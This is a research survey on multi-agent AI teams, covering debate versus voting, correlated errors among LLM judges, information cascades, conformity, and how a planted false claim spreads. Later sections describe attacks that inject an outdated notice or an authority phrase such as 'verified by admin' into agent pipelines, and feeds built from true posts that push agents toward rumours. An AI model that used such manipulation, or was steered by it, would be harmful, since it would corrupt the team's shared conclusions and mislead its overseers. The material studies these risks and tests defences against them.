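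Copying is part of the reason big teams do poorly. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads a good solution quickly, but it can leave everyone on a large team working on the same one. The biggest teams also had a less complete index to their forum, so poor navigation may have played a part. Luck may have too, since Wang and colleagues ran each team size only one to five times.

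How much agents show one another also matters. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, tested different models on 11 tasks with automatic scorers. When agents read one another's complete solutions, their proposals became alike within one round. Even a reliable scorer can only identify the best solution among those the agents have tried, so it can't reveal a better approach that they all missed.

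An agent's own history can narrow its search in a similar way. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, gave teams and separate agents the same amount of money. On one task, communication alone put a team of four 13% ahead, but on another the team was slightly behind. Progress then slowed for both. When the team kept only its best solution and restarted with empty contexts, it improved again and finished 10% ahead of the separate agents on average over four tasks.

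We can't credit all of that to sharing, because the separate agents in the main comparison never started afresh. In a smaller test on a programming contest, Tan and colleagues let both groups start afresh. The team improved by 9.2% and the separate agents by 7.0%, but the separate agents started from a better solution and finished slightly ahead. With three runs each, chance could easily explain the difference.

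When Wang and colleagues routed everything through an orchestrator instead of the forum on three tasks, the teams did worse than separate agents at every budget. Letting workers message each other may not fix this. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), any agent could message any other, but most messages were status reports to a lead agent that already received each worker's results. Messaging made no clear difference to the two stronger models and lowered the weakest one's score by 4.4 to 7.1 points.

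### Searching for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger search, in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but all received the same instructions and shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether each submission was valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran separate agents assigned to particular parts of the code.

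With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team of agents found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. The team used about four times as many tokens (27 million against 6.5 million) and found roughly three times as many flaws per token. But the team could look anywhere, while Anthropic had told the separate agents to concentrate on each project's core directories. About half of the team's findings were outside those directories. Inside them, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per finding.

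Most of the apparent gain in efficiency therefore seems to come from where the agents looked. The forum may have helped them choose, since they built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. Anthropic didn't run a group of 45 agents with the same freedom and no forum, which would have settled this. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the team missed nine of the 21 that the separate agents had found. Anyone who wants to find as many flaws as possible has reason to use both methods.

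The arbiter mattered because 45 agents could easily report the same flaw many times under different descriptions. Anthropic doesn't report how many submissions the arbiter rejected, or whether it triggered each flaw or judged it by reading. The 266 flaws are therefore those the arbiter accepted, and it's unclear how much the agents' reviews of one another contributed.

### Building a game together

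In the flaw search, one agent's mistake didn't spoil another's work. The agents in Anthropic's second experiment depended on one another more. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play on a web page. They shared a forum and a code repository, where agents proposed each change as a pull request that someone then had to merge into the main version.

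Anthropic tracked the share of pull requests that the agents merged, as well as code sharing, which is roughly how much of the code in an agent's files other agents wrote. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. The share of pull requests they merged fell steeply as the teams grew. With 80 agents, the Sonnet team opened 876 pull requests and the Opus team opened 980, and both left most of them open.

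Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but the typical agent avoided conflict by working almost entirely in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both merged most of their work and shared a good deal of code. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

All the games were bad. They didn't run at a speed suited to people, and their interfaces were very hard to understand. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste and says they need a lot of human direction for this kind of work. A merge shows that a change fits into the code, but the agents had no scorer to measure whether it made the game better.

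### When agents exchange only opinions

In a debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a majority vote on the agents' first answers. Across seven sets of questions, a single Qwen2.5-7B agent averaged 72.1%, while five agents averaged 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with voting. Voting also beat debate with Llama 3.1 8B, by 72.4% to 69.9%.

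Choi and colleagues explain this with a model that treats an agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose an agent has three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, and answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. It is right 60% of the time. It then hears an answer from another agent with the same odds and adds a matching ball. If the other agent is right, which happens 60% of the time, the first agent now has four right balls out of six. If the other agent is wrong, it has three out of six. Its average chance of being right is still 60% (0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6).

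Mathematicians call this a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current one. Debate moves individual agents towards or away from the truth, but on average it doesn't make them more accurate. Voting does better. If five such agents independently answer a question with two options, the majority is right 68% of the time.

Real debates don't always follow the theoretical model. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 small models and found that agents corrected mistakes more often than they abandoned right answers. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. But three agents debating for three rounds averaged 84.4% accuracy, while a vote on nine separate answers reached 84.8%, and the debate used 3.4 times as many tokens.

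Debate can also make answers worse. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the model Ministral-3-8B scored 20.7% on hard arithmetic problems after debating with copies of itself, compared with 24.7% when it gave a single answer and 48.3% when it reviewed its own work alone. Mixing models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) found that teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member on standard tests, even when the researchers told them which member knew most. The agents tended to look for a compromise between the expert's view and the others'.

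### A discovery that others can test

Another experiment by Choi and colleagues helps connect these results with Park and colleagues' teams. They checked the agents' answers against the correct ones during the debate, and once an agent got a question right, they fixed its answer. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% from voting. Some of this gain comes from having more attempts, since an agent needs to be right only once. But the agents exchanged the same kind of messages as before, and they also did better because other agents could no longer talk them out of a right answer.

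A scorer does something similar for a team working on a packing program. If a2 tries a1's idea and the score falls, a2 can go back to its previous version. The team loses some time on bad ideas but keeps the good ones, which everyone can then build on. An agent in an ordinary debate has no such test for rejecting a confident wrong answer, so it can lose a right answer as easily as gain one.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate can improve on the neutral model if agents attach confidence scores to their answers and those scores tend to be higher for correct answers. Starting with more varied answers also helps. *When Debate Helps* (2026) similarly finds larger gains where a correct answer is more often among the first proposals. But a confidence score is a much weaker test than running a program, because it still comes from an agent.

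Many research claims fall in between. If A posts only that method X adds 3 points, B has learned little more than A's opinion. With A's script and a scorer that uses fresh questions, B can test the claim itself, but it would need far more than 200 questions before it could accept method X as an improvement the way a2 could accept a higher packing score.

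## How much does agreement among agents prove?

Suppose agents C, D and E each read A's post that method X adds 3 points and mark it "verified". An agent that arrives later will probably trust three marks more than one. That extra trust is justified only if all three would rarely approve the same false claim, which depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### From one approval to three

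Bayes' rule gives the value of an approval. It is simplest to use with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

$$\text{odds after approval} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{approval if true})}{P(\text{approval if false})}$$

If a verifier approves 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, one approval multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.8/0.2, or 4. When only 20 of every 100 posted claims are true, the verifier approves 16 of those 20 and 16 of the 80 false ones, so an approved claim is still as likely to be false as true.

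Suppose three such verifiers judge independently, meaning that once we know whether a claim is true, one verifier's verdict doesn't help predict the others'. All three approve a true claim with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and a false one with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Three approvals therefore multiply the odds that the claim is true by 0.512/0.008 = 64, making it 94% likely to be true.

But perhaps C, D and E are copies of one model, and half the time all three merely follow one common judgement, such as a belief that techniques like method X usually work. In those cases they approve or reject together, still approving 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The other half of the time they judge independently. The chance that all three approve is then:

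- for a true claim, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.656
- for a false claim, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104

The odds rise by a factor of 0.656/0.104, or about 6.3, which makes the claim 61% likely to be true. Three approvals are somewhat stronger evidence than one, but only about a tenth as strong as they seem. Nearly all of the 0.104 chance that all three agents approve a false claim comes from the common judgement.

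Adding verifiers doesn't fix this. With ten, unanimous approval multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 4.5, less than with three. Ten independent verifiers would all approve a true claim just 11% of the time, so when all ten approve, they are probably following the common judgement. In this simple model, nine approvals and one rejection would be much stronger evidence than ten approvals, because the rejection shows that the verifiers judged separately.

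### The effective number of votes

The same problem can be put as a count. The effective number of votes is the number of fully independent judges that would be as informative as a given panel of correlated ones. For k judges it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

where r is the mean error correlation between pairs of judges. If r is 0, two judges are wrong together no more often than chance predicts, and if r is 1, they are wrong on exactly the same items.

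The formula comes from averaging. If each judge's errors have variance v, the average of n independent judges has variance v/n. Correlated errors cancel less well, so the average of k correlated judges has variance (v/k)(1 + (k − 1)r). Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula. In the example above, r is 0.5, so the three verifiers count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for a panel of language models. Each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left the question open. There were 1,000 such pairs. A hundred people had labelled each one, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. The nine judges came from seven model families:

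- OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini
- Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro
- Alibaba's Qwen3-32B
- Mistral Large 3
- DeepSeek-V3

Individually, the nine judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. Their mean error correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Its majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than Qwen3-32B alone (71.8%). Kohli calculates that the majority answer would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had the same error rates but made errors independently.

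All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such pair. This is partly because the judges shared a tendency to answer "contradiction". That label made up about half of the wrong answers on those pairs but was correct for only 16.5% of the whole set. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, or 9%.

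Adding more judges of the same kind would not help much. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/r, which here is 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. The first five judges are worth 1.96 votes, and the last four add only 0.22. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) gives a similar figure for a different labelling task, in which five models were worth about 1.6 votes.

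### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the judges have similar error rates, equal votes and about the same correlation between every pair. In Kohli's panel the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a second method that doesn't assume equal correlations gave 2.16 votes, so the average was good enough to use in the formula. The limit of 2.6 also assumes that every new judge resembles the existing ones, so a judge with unrelated errors would add more.

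An effective number of votes can't be used directly in Bayes' rule either. In the example with three verifiers, 1.5 effective votes would multiply the odds by 4<sup>1.5</sup>, or 8, but the correct factor was 6.3.

A deeper difficulty is that correlations between pairs don't determine how the whole group behaves. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that panels with the same error rates and the same pairwise correlations can differ in how often every member is wrong. A small example shows how. Judges P, Q and R answer ten yes-or-no questions:

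| Question | Who is wrong in panel 1 | Who is wrong in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P and Q | P, Q and R |
| 2 | P and R | P |
| 3 | Q and R | Q |
| 4 | Nobody | R |
| 5 to 10 | Nobody | Nobody |

In both panels, every judge gets two questions wrong and every pair of judges shares one mistake. The correlation is 0.375 in both, so both panels are worth 1.7 votes. Yet the majority is right on seven questions in panel 1, which is worse than any single judge, and on nine in panel 2. Unanimous answers are always right in panel 1, but one of the seven in panel 2 is wrong. Knowing how far to trust unanimous answers therefore requires measuring directly how often they are right.

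Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain with so few problems, and some of the 17 might be mistakes in the answer key, but the gap suggests that pairwise correlations understate the risk of every model failing on the same problem.

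Judging research also differs greatly from labelling sentences. Kohli's judges had no tools and saw only the two sentences, and the "correct" answer was a majority opinion, sometimes a narrow one. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. Verifiers of a research claim can run code and look for different evidence, which might make their errors less alike. But they may all rely on A's script, and a team of agents often consists of copies of one model, whereas Kohli's panel had nine models from seven families. So the figure of 2.18 shouldn't be applied to a research workspace, where r would have to be measured on claims already known to be true or false.

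### Juries and missile programs

In his jury theorem of 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong, their majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%.

Versions of the theorem for correlated votes are less encouraging. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) traces them back at least to Ladha. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) assumes that one hidden factor makes some questions harder for every model. If each model is right 70% of the time and that factor accounts for half the variation in their underlying performance, even an unlimited number of models would together be right only 77% of the time.

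Software engineers tested the independence assumption in the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and a vote decides between the outputs. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. They worked alone from the same specification. Their programs were very reliable, and six never failed in a million tests. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number at 127 if failures were independent.

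One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this from the angle at one of the points, which must be 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blame a weak grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear. Without copying from one another, the students had found the same part of the problem difficult and made the same mistake there.

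In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to coding agents from several companies. Of the 48 programs that passed an entrance test, 27 never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. The most common fault was again geometrical. The programs had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many calculated the circle through all three, which can be larger.

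Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting prevents a failure when only one of the three programs has the fault, but not when two of them share it.

### Why agents make the same mistakes

One cause of shared errors is common training data. If much of the writing that two models learned from makes the same false claim about training methods, both may repeat it, whichever company built them. Developers also train models on other models' answers, a practice called distillation, which can pass on errors along with skills. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit that lists both causes, along with similar methods of alignment, the training that shapes how a model behaves.

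Sharing a base model links agents' answers more strongly. In the extreme case, a team asks one model the same question repeatedly and treats consistent answers as a sign of truth. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with graduate-level science questions, collecting 50 answers at a time from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and its usual answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. A repeated answer shows what the model tends to say, which may be wrong.

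Shared prompts can also matter, because agents with the same instructions start from the same point. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents on the same model came online at the same moment, and 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents had to build "something impressive", more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. The matching choices don't measure error correlation, since a branch name, for example, can't be right or wrong, but they do show that random variation alone does little to separate agents that share a model and a context.

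Rewording the prompt seems to help little. Kohli tried different wordings, which barely changed the number of effective votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. But all nine judges received the same new prompt each time, so this doesn't show what would happen if each judge had a different one.

The fourth cause is common sources. If C and D both search the web and find the blog post that credits method X with 3 points, their agreement rests on one piece of evidence. The same applies if they test method X separately on the same 200 questions. None of these causes requires the agents to communicate. If they also read one another's posts, conformity can add to the problem.

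### Different companies, similar errors

Choosing verifiers from different companies should remove some of these links. Several groups have measured how much difference it makes to the error correlation:

| Study and task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, hard exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |

In Kohli's *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than the rest, and the three most similar pairs each paired models from different companies.

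Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a larger drop in correlation may achieve little. If two verifiers wrongly accept shares p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> of false claims, the share that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the share of false claims that two independent verifiers would both accept by chance, and the second is the increase due to correlated errors. If each verifier accepts 20% of false claims and r is 0.36, they jointly accept 9.8%. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but lowering each verifier's error rate to 15% reduces it more, to 6.8%.

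Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of false claims accepted by both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Models also judge similar models' answers leniently. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B mark other models' answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%). The same bias appeared across nine judges and extended to similar models from other companies.

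### Do stronger models err more alike?

The largest study suggests that models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the exam answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for whether the same company made them. On the first leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for having the same maker. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

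Two features of exams may exaggerate this. Wrong options are rarely equally plausible, so two models can pick the same one without having learned the same falsehood. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. And if the answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly are all counted as making the same mistake, which affects the most accurate models most. In the study of rough estimates, finding and removing such errors changed the results little, but its models were small.

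The results for code are different. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). The stronger models failed on more distinctive sets of tests than the weaker ones, whose failures resembled one another. Programs from different models still failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, or 24% if all five came from one model.

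Correlation also changes with the task, even for the same two families. The Claude and Gemini models were the most similar pair in Kohli's panel, with a correlation of 0.60, and in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) their forecasting errors correlated at 0.74. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), where they were the two best of ten models, the correlation was only 0.12 over 62 questions. A team therefore can't assume that a published correlation between two models will hold for its own research.

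Stronger models make fewer errors, even if their errors are more alike. Suppose two verifiers each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. By Gorbett and colleagues' formula, both accept 8.8% of false claims. If better verifiers each accept 5%, with a correlation of 0.6, both accept 3.1%, so fewer false claims in the workspace get two approvals. But the second verifier now misses 62% of the first one's errors, up from 44%. As models improve, a second verifier of this kind may therefore catch a smaller share of the first one's errors.

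## How does an unsupported claim become a shared conclusion?

Verifiers can make the same mistake even without communicating. In a shared workspace, they usually also read one another's verdicts, so a mistake by one or two agents can become the whole team's view. Agents can also settle on a view so early that they ignore the fact that would have corrected it.

### Copying a wrong start

Suppose several agents check method X one after another, and it starts with a 50% chance of working. Each agent runs its own small test, which gives the right answer 70% of the time, and reads the verdicts already posted. It then posts only a verdict, "works" or "doesn't work", without any data. It chooses the verdict the evidence favours, or tosses a coin if the evidence is balanced.

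Suppose method X doesn't work. The first agent has only its own test to go on, so it wrongly posts "works" 30% of the time. When it does, the second agent agrees if its own test also favours "works" (30%). If its test favours the opposite verdict (70%), the evidence is balanced, so it flips a coin and posts "works" half the time. The chance that both agents are wrong is therefore 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195. Similarly, the chance that both are right is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595. In the other 21% of cases their verdicts cancel out, so the third agent is in the same position as the first.

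If the first two verdicts are both "works", the third agent posts "works" too, whatever its own test shows. A contrary result would cancel only the first verdict, and the second would still be slight evidence for "works". The fourth agent can work out that the third agent's verdict did not depend on its test, so it learns nothing from that verdict and also posts "works", as does every later agent. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described this pattern in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992).

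The sequence settles on the wrong verdict with probability 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. That is only slightly better than the 30% error rate of one agent working alone, and adding more agents doesn't help. If eleven agents vote without seeing one another's verdicts, the majority is wrong only about 8% of the time.

Every agent in the cascade reasons sensibly from what it can see, but a verdict doesn't reveal the test result behind it. If the agents posted those results instead, the eleventh could count all eleven and would also be wrong only 8% of the time.

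A cascade also looks like much stronger evidence than it is. Ten matching verdicts should put the odds that the verdict is right at about 3 to 1 (0.595/0.195), because all but the first two usually add nothing. An agent that treated them as ten independent tests would put the odds at about 4,800 to 1. At 3 to 1, a contrary result from one new test that is right 80% of the time would be enough to change the verdict, but an agent that believed the higher figure would probably see no reason to run the test.

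### Hiding disagreement

The agents in this example weigh the evidence perfectly. Real agents may also show conformity, a tendency to adopt the view others have stated regardless of their own evidence. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models how conformity can keep a wrong majority in place.

In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority it sees may hide this and state the majority's answer, which it does with probability c. Having done so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. If it states its own view instead, the visible disagreement can lead agents to reconsider, and on balance this moves them towards the right answer at a rate γ (gamma). Suppose nearly everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. In each round, the group of correct agents shrinks by a fraction ca and grows by a fraction (1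 − c)γ. It grows overall only if c is below a critical value:

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

With a at 0.5 and γ at 0.6, the critical rate of hiding disagreement is 0.6/1.1, or 55%. If agents hide their disagreement 30% of the time, the correct minority initially grows by 27% a round. If they hide it 70% of the time, the minority initially shrinks by 17% a round, and the team stays wrong.

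Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models working in teams on puzzles in which each agent held some of the clues. They checked what an agent privately thought by asking it the same question separately and telling it that nobody would see the answer. Teams gained less from discussion the further their rate of hidden disagreement exceeded the critical value, as the model predicts. Telling agents to answer honestly lowered that rate, and telling them to value cohesion raised it.

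Forcing agents to state their own answers doesn't always help. When Mansuri and colleagues did this, only GPT-4o-mini's teams improved, because the other three models were already giving the same answer in public and in private. Models that reason at length before answering hid their disagreement less often, but they changed their private answers to match the majority more often, and their teams did better with the reasoning switched off. The agents could post only a recommendation and one clue per round, without any argument, so a fuller discussion might go differently.

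### How far one planted error travels

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model how a single false claim spreads, much as epidemiologists model an infection. An agent has adopted the claim if its work relies on the claim, even if the agent never repeats its wording. The adoption probability, s<sub>i</sub>(t), is the chance that agent i has adopted the claim by round t, and the error coverage, S(t), is the average of these probabilities across the team. They count the result as a false consensus if S(t) rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds, which excludes a brief spread that the team then corrects.

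From one round to the next, the adoption probability changes as follows:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_{j}\big(1-\beta\, s_j(t)\big)\Big]$$

Here δ (delta) is the chance that an agent drops the claim, β (beta) is the chance that one agent's message persuades a reader, and the product covers every agent whose messages agent i reads. If β is 0.37, an agent that reads a message from one agent that has adopted the claim has a 37% chance of adopting it too. If it reads messages from three such agents, the chance is 1 − 0.63³, or 75%, even if all three are repeating the same source.

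A rare error grows at first if βρ > δ, where ρ (rho) depends on who reads whom. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another, and 2 for a manager exchanging messages with four workers. For the group of five, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025, so βρ is 1.48, far above δ. The error would spread at first even if every agent forgot it after each round, because δ would then be 1, its maximum.

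The rule doesn't work for a one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the one before it. ρ is 0 in such a chain, so the rule predicts no growth, but in Xie and colleagues' test the error reached 92% of the chain. The rule detects growth through feedback, but an error can pass down a chain without feedback. Xie and colleagues treat the rule as a rough guide.

These estimates come from how often agents repeated a meaningless codeword, which shows how text gets copied but not how agents come to believe it. The model's predictions of coverage are typically off by about 17 percentage points when the message is a false claim that matters to the task, compared with 3 to 7 points for the codeword.

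### Who the error seems to come from

In their main experiment, Xie and colleagues gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice saying that a data source had moved. They tried this in six toolkits for building agent teams. In five of them every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth 89% did. Several of the teams included a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent, but these agents didn't reliably stop the claim from spreading.

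These rates are probably higher than for an ordinary post, because the notice was part of the first agent's instructions, which agents normally follow. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a false claim as a plain message, it reached the final result in no more than 12% of tasks in nearly every setting. But when they added a phrase such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin", the claim reached the final result in 85% to 100% of tasks in five of the six toolkits. Relying on C's post that method X is "verified" is therefore risky, since C may have read only A's summary.

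How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two toolkits where a manager directs the workers, an error that started with the manager reached the whole team, while one that started with a worker reached only 10% of the team in one toolkit and 16% in the other, because it had to get past the manager first.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time, as agents build plans and code on them. This is plausible, but they measure how much contaminated work agents produce before the correction, which was 1.0 rounds when the researchers intervened at the second step and 3.9 at the sixth. That amount would rise with any delay, even if late corrections worked as well as early ones.

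### Holding back unconfirmed claims

Their remedy is a program that checks every message passing between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. If a claim follows from the record, the program lets it through. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns the message to the agent that sent it, along with the conflicting evidence. The program treats any other claim as uncertain. At the fastest setting, it passes the claim on with a warning, while at the strictest it first checks the claim against a store of reference information with the help of another language model.

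| Defence | Runs with an uninfected final result | Tokens per usable, uninfected result |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 12,749 |
| Program, fastest setting | 89% | 21,227 |
| Program, checking uncertain claims from influential agents | 93% | 30,844 |
| Program, strictest setting | 94% | 57,610 |

The defence depends on blocking false claims. When Xie and colleagues let the program detect them but not block them, only 3% of runs stayed uninfected, about the same as with no defence (2%). The results also varied by toolkit. In one toolkit, the fastest setting kept only 58% of runs uninfected when the false claim cited company policy.

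The program slows the spread but may not stop it. When Xie and colleagues fitted their model to two of the defended teams, βρ was much smaller but still above δ. The program cut coverage at the end of the runs from 76–80% to 4–18%, but the model implies that coverage would have kept rising in a longer job. Research is also harder to check than these tests, where claims could be checked against the reference store. No reference store holds the answer to whether method X works, so A's claim would stay uncertain. If the program wrongly confirmed it, later claims that followed from it would pass without further checks.

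### Do ordinary errors spread as easily?

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, studied mistakes that agents make by themselves when answering factual questions. His model doesn't use one fixed chance of persuasion. The chance that an agent adopts another's claim rises with the confidence of the source and its influence in the network, and falls with the amount of disagreement between the two agents:

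$$P = \sigma(\beta_1 \times \text{confidence} - \beta_2 \times \text{disagreement} + \beta_3 \times \text{influence})$$

The function σ (sigma) turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the first two weights are 4, influence is zero and disagreement is 0.5. Stating a claim with confidence 0.9 instead of 0.5 then raises its chance of adoption from 50% to 83%. In this model, a summary that changes "method X may help" to "method X reliably helps" spreads the claim further without new evidence.

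Jamshidi gave 1,317 questions to teams of six different agents, which read one another's answers over five rounds. He estimated a reproduction number, which is roughly how many other agents pick up an error from each agent that has it. Without a defence it was 1.08, just high enough for errors to keep spreading. It was highest, at 1.21, in networks where a few agents had most of the connections.

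This is much milder than the near-total spread in Xie and colleagues' main experiment. One likely reason is that Jamshidi's agents ran on different models and answered general-knowledge questions, so an agent that received a wrong answer may well have known the right one. Xie and colleagues' agents had no prior knowledge of where a project's data was stored. A claim about a new experiment is more like the data notice, since other agents can't recall the answer and must either test the claim or trust it.

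Jamshidi's defence checks claims against outside sources, gives less weight to agents that have been unreliable, and cuts off the least reliable ones. It lowered the share of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%, so 61% of them remained. It also lowered the reproduction number to 0.81, which is below the level at which false claims keep spreading.

### True posts and a false connection

A program that checks claims one at a time can miss an error that agents make when they combine them. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, built misleading feeds entirely from posts that were consistent with the record. In one feed, about the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo, posts reported that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was at the scene as the attack began, and later that he had died. All five agents that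 read the feed concluded that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths.

Hu and colleagues repeated this with 1,090 rumours from six news events. Each agent read a feed and wrote a report without being told which rumour the feed was meant to suggest, then decided whether the feed supported that rumour. Twelve of the 14 models wrongly accepted more than 65% of the rumours.

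Two kinds of further review helped little. When five agents voted, the majority accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the models. Hu and colleagues also gave a judge the original feed along with the five reports, so it could look for the missing connection itself. The judge still accepted 58% to 70% of the rumours.

The agents in this test all filled the same gap in the same feed. They didn't persuade each other, because they never saw one another's reports, but the judge still received five confident accounts of what was missing. B could create a similar gap by posting that it has switched to method X, and later that it has reached 76%, without mentioning that it also added method Y.

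These acceptance rates come from feeds that Hu and colleagues designed to mislead. One model chose suggestive posts, another arranged them, and a third sent weak drafts back for revision. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, acceptance was 77% with this procedure and 27% when a single agent wrote the feed from one prompt. The tests also used small or older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the judge had only 14 billion parameters. Stronger models might detect more of the gaps.

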